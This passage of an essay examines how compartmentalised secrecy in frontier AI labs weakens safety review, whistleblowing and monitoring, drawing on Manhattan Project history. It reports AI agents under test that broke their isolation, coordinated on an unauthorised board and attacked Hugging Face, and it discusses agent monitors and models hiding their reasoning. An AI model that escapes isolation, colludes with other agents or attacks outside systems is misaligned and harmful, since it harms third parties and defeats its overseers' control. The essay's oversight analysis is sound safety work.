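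Some workers quit. One man told his manager that he was leaving Oak Ridge because the plant's chimneys, which were actually air intakes, never produced any smoke, so he thought it could not be doing real war work. Managers tried to raise morale with organised sport, including 81 softball teams.

Los Alamos had different rules because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists needed weekly meetings to solve difficult problems. In June 1943 he wrote a policy intended as a compromise between the free exchange most of them wanted and Groves's compartments, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. This openness applied only within the laboratory. That month, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Los Alamos and Chicago could tell each other, and named the people who could do it. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to visit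 Chicago.

At Los Alamos, a team of young technicians ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the team, Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them what the numbers meant. They then solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate, and invented better methods. The explanation does not account for all of the improvement, because Feynman had also replaced a distracted manager and the team had begun to run several problems at once.

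Nobody can compare the Manhattan Project with an identical one under looser rules, but Groves accepted exceptions to compartmentalisation mainly for people working on unsolved problems. Frontier AI research is more like their work than like running a uranium plant, so strict compartments would probably slow it considerably.

### What reviewers at AI companies can see

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was developing important projects under a similar system, called "tenting", in which only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data. Staff working on o1, a model released in 2024, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. This made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, in a quotation repeated in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens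 internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the particular things they needed.

The Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company, and the other outlets repeated its story without confirming it independently. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the changes accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident.

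A company can also protect a model's weights without compartmentalising knowledge about the model. In May 2025, Anthropic described security measures including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. With these measures, an employee cannot easily steal the weights alone but can still discuss the model's behaviour with colleagues.

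Dividing knowledge does more harm to safety reviews, because a danger may come from a combination of parts. Suppose an AI system has 12 components, and four teams review three each. The components form 66 pairs, but each team can examine only three pairs, so 54 go unexamined. A tool for running code and a store of passwords might each pass a review and still be dangerous together. At Oak Ridge, Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so the boxes in the two rooms could have been dangerous together even if separate inspectors had found each room safe.

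The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Spreading reviewers among product teams could help them understand each product better, but somebody would still have to combine their findings.

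### Knowing what is wrong, and whom to tell

An engineer who finds a model running without its usual filters may have discovered a serious breach or another team's approved test. If she is not cleared for the other team's work, she cannot find out which, and asking might break the rules.

Even someone who knows what is wrong may have nobody to tell. In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard wanted the government to consider the consequences of using the bomb. He saw no point in going to Groves, and secrecy left no intermediate level of government he could approach. The president was the only person he felt sure he could tell. Roosevelt died before Szilard could get a memorandum to him. Szilard then looked for a colleague from Kansas City, where President Truman had connections, and got an appointment at the White House within days.

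That summer, Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb and sent it through official channels. It went from Compton to another officer and then to Groves, who did not forward it to the secretary of war until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves had disliked Szilard from the start and, at worst, suspected him of being an enemy agent, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Groves should not have been able to hold up a criticism of his own project, even though Truman might have rejected the petition anyway.

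OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, has a similar weakness. Reports go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. Staff who lose their jobs could also lose large future payouts. A good internal channel matters because most people try one first. About three-quarters of those who have received whistleblower awards from the US securities regulator had first raised the problem inside their organisation.

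Some staff may fear going to the government. A former researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* said AI labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. Other insiders said executives had dismissed their concerns about security. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous claims, but employees who believe them have a reason to stay silent.

Legal protection was patchy at the end of 2025.

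| Law | Whom it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents | Contractors, and engineers in other jobs who may see a danger first |
| US rules for federal contractors, first passed in 2013 | Contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Dangers whose likelihood or timing is hard to establish |
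| The EU's whistleblowing directive of 2019 | People who report breaches of EU law | Dangerous conduct that breaks no EU law |

Compartmentalisation widens these gaps. SB 53 requires an employee who reports a danger to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has broken the law. Someone who sees only a small part of a project may be unable to meet that test. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Other laws, such as those that protect people who report financial misconduct, may help.

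Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by December and, according to the publication Transformer, was unlikely to do so soon. The EU had meanwhile opened a secure online tool for reporting AI companies. Such a tool gives employees somewhere to report a problem, but they still have to know that the problem exists.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

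In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber capabilities at the time. Its own technical report and press accounts give this order of events:

- From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.
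- On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on it.

Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. It overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped running, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood could not establish why the agents stopped, but thought that OpenAI had probably ended much of the attack by accident when it shut down the tests without realising what the agents were doing.

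Compartments among OpenAI's staff did not necessarily cause the delay, because a company whose employees share everything can still fail to monitor its software. According to Fortune, commentators criticised the reports for not explaining why OpenAI lacked better monitoring.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

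### When AI agents do the work

Software seems well suited to the need-to-know rule, because a company can give an agent access to only a single folder. The July attack shows that the company also has to test whether its agents are isolated, and keep testing while they work.

Companies have good reasons to give AI agents wide access. An agent looking for the cause of a failed training run may need code and records from five teams. Anyone who took control of that agent could learn the secrets of all five without recruiting an employee. An engineer could also ask the agent about a project she was not cleared for, unless the company limited its answers to what each user was cleared to know.

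If people remain in compartments while agents work across them, the agents will know more about the whole project than almost any of the people supervising them. Kokotajlo's worry that too few people would check such a system becomes more serious if each of them sees only part of it.

Agents also produce far more records than a person can read, so a company might divide the reading among reviewers. Suppose 100 reviewers each read the records of 12 agents, and 50 of the 1,200 agents each try once to enter the same outside company's network. Most reviewers would see at most one attempt, and those who saw one might dismiss it as a mistake. Someone who could search all the records would see 50 attempts on the same target.

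In August 2026, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring all uses of its Astra model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*. Automated systems check the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of trouble. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI stops the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

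Stopping work by default after an alert is sensible, because the reviewer does not have to prove that anything is wrong. But a reviewer who is not cleared for the project may be unable to confirm that an alert is false. Harmless work would stop too, and managers would have a reason to loosen the rule. An automated monitor could check every team's records without revealing them to other teams. However, it might share the agents' faults if it came from the same family of models, and some people would still need enough access to check its findings.

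### Giving some people the whole picture

The most direct remedy is to let a few independent reviewers see everything. At the higher of Grimes's two estimated leak rates, adding 20 people would raise the chance of exposure by about half a percentage point a year. That is a small increase in risk for the chance to check the 54 pairs of components that no team could examine. But these reviewers would be the best targets for a foreign spy, since recruiting just one would give access to everything. A project could reduce that risk by having them work in pairs at a secure site and leave all their notes there.

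Reviewers also need power, or managers can ignore them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which imagines a single American project under government control, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Before training a model, letting staff use it or giving it access to more systems, developers would have to convince well over half of the board that the step was safe.

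Incident reports would reach many more people than full access does, while revealing less to each of them. Under the same proposal, technical teams would report every quarter, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could follow the example of a US government system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

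These reports would go up to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors. But the staff at Oak Ridge needed a warning from another laboratory, so a project should also send warnings between teams, explaining a danger and its cause but leaving out the purpose of the work. Feynman taught the Oak Ridge staff how neutrons behave without teaching them how to build a bomb. Other warnings would be harder to separate from the secret. If a new training method caused a model to hide its reasoning, a useful warning would have to describe the method, and the project might send the warning only to teams that could plausibly use that method.

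Staff who cannot see the whole project could still have the power to stop part of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as any worker can on a Toyota production line. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. This suits a divided project because employees could act on a suspicion without proof. If each of 500 employees raised one false alarm every two years and each alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about ten days a year. A saboteur could misuse the power, so the project might instead let staff request a halt and require reviewers to answer quickly.

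For longer disputes, the proposal follows a process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel examines an employee's technical objection. The panel members ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. In an AI project, a representative could present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous. But compartments make anonymity difficult. If only four people know about a failed test, their manager can be sure that one of them reported it. Reviewers could make the source harder to identify by regularly interviewing everyone on every team.

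None of this helps if the project's leaders are the ones hiding the danger. Staff then need someone outside the project who is cleared to hear secrets and can act on them, such as an inspector, a judge or a legislative committee. They also need legal protection that doesn't depend on information they can't get. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up will make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring proof of a specific danger.

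If the rule that staff are supposed to enforce is secret, a government could instead give them a list of things to report. For example, it could ask engineers to tell an inspector about any training run above a certain size, and set that size well below the secret limit. The engineers would not know which runs were forbidden, but the inspector would. A spy who obtained the list would learn only that the limit was above the reporting level.
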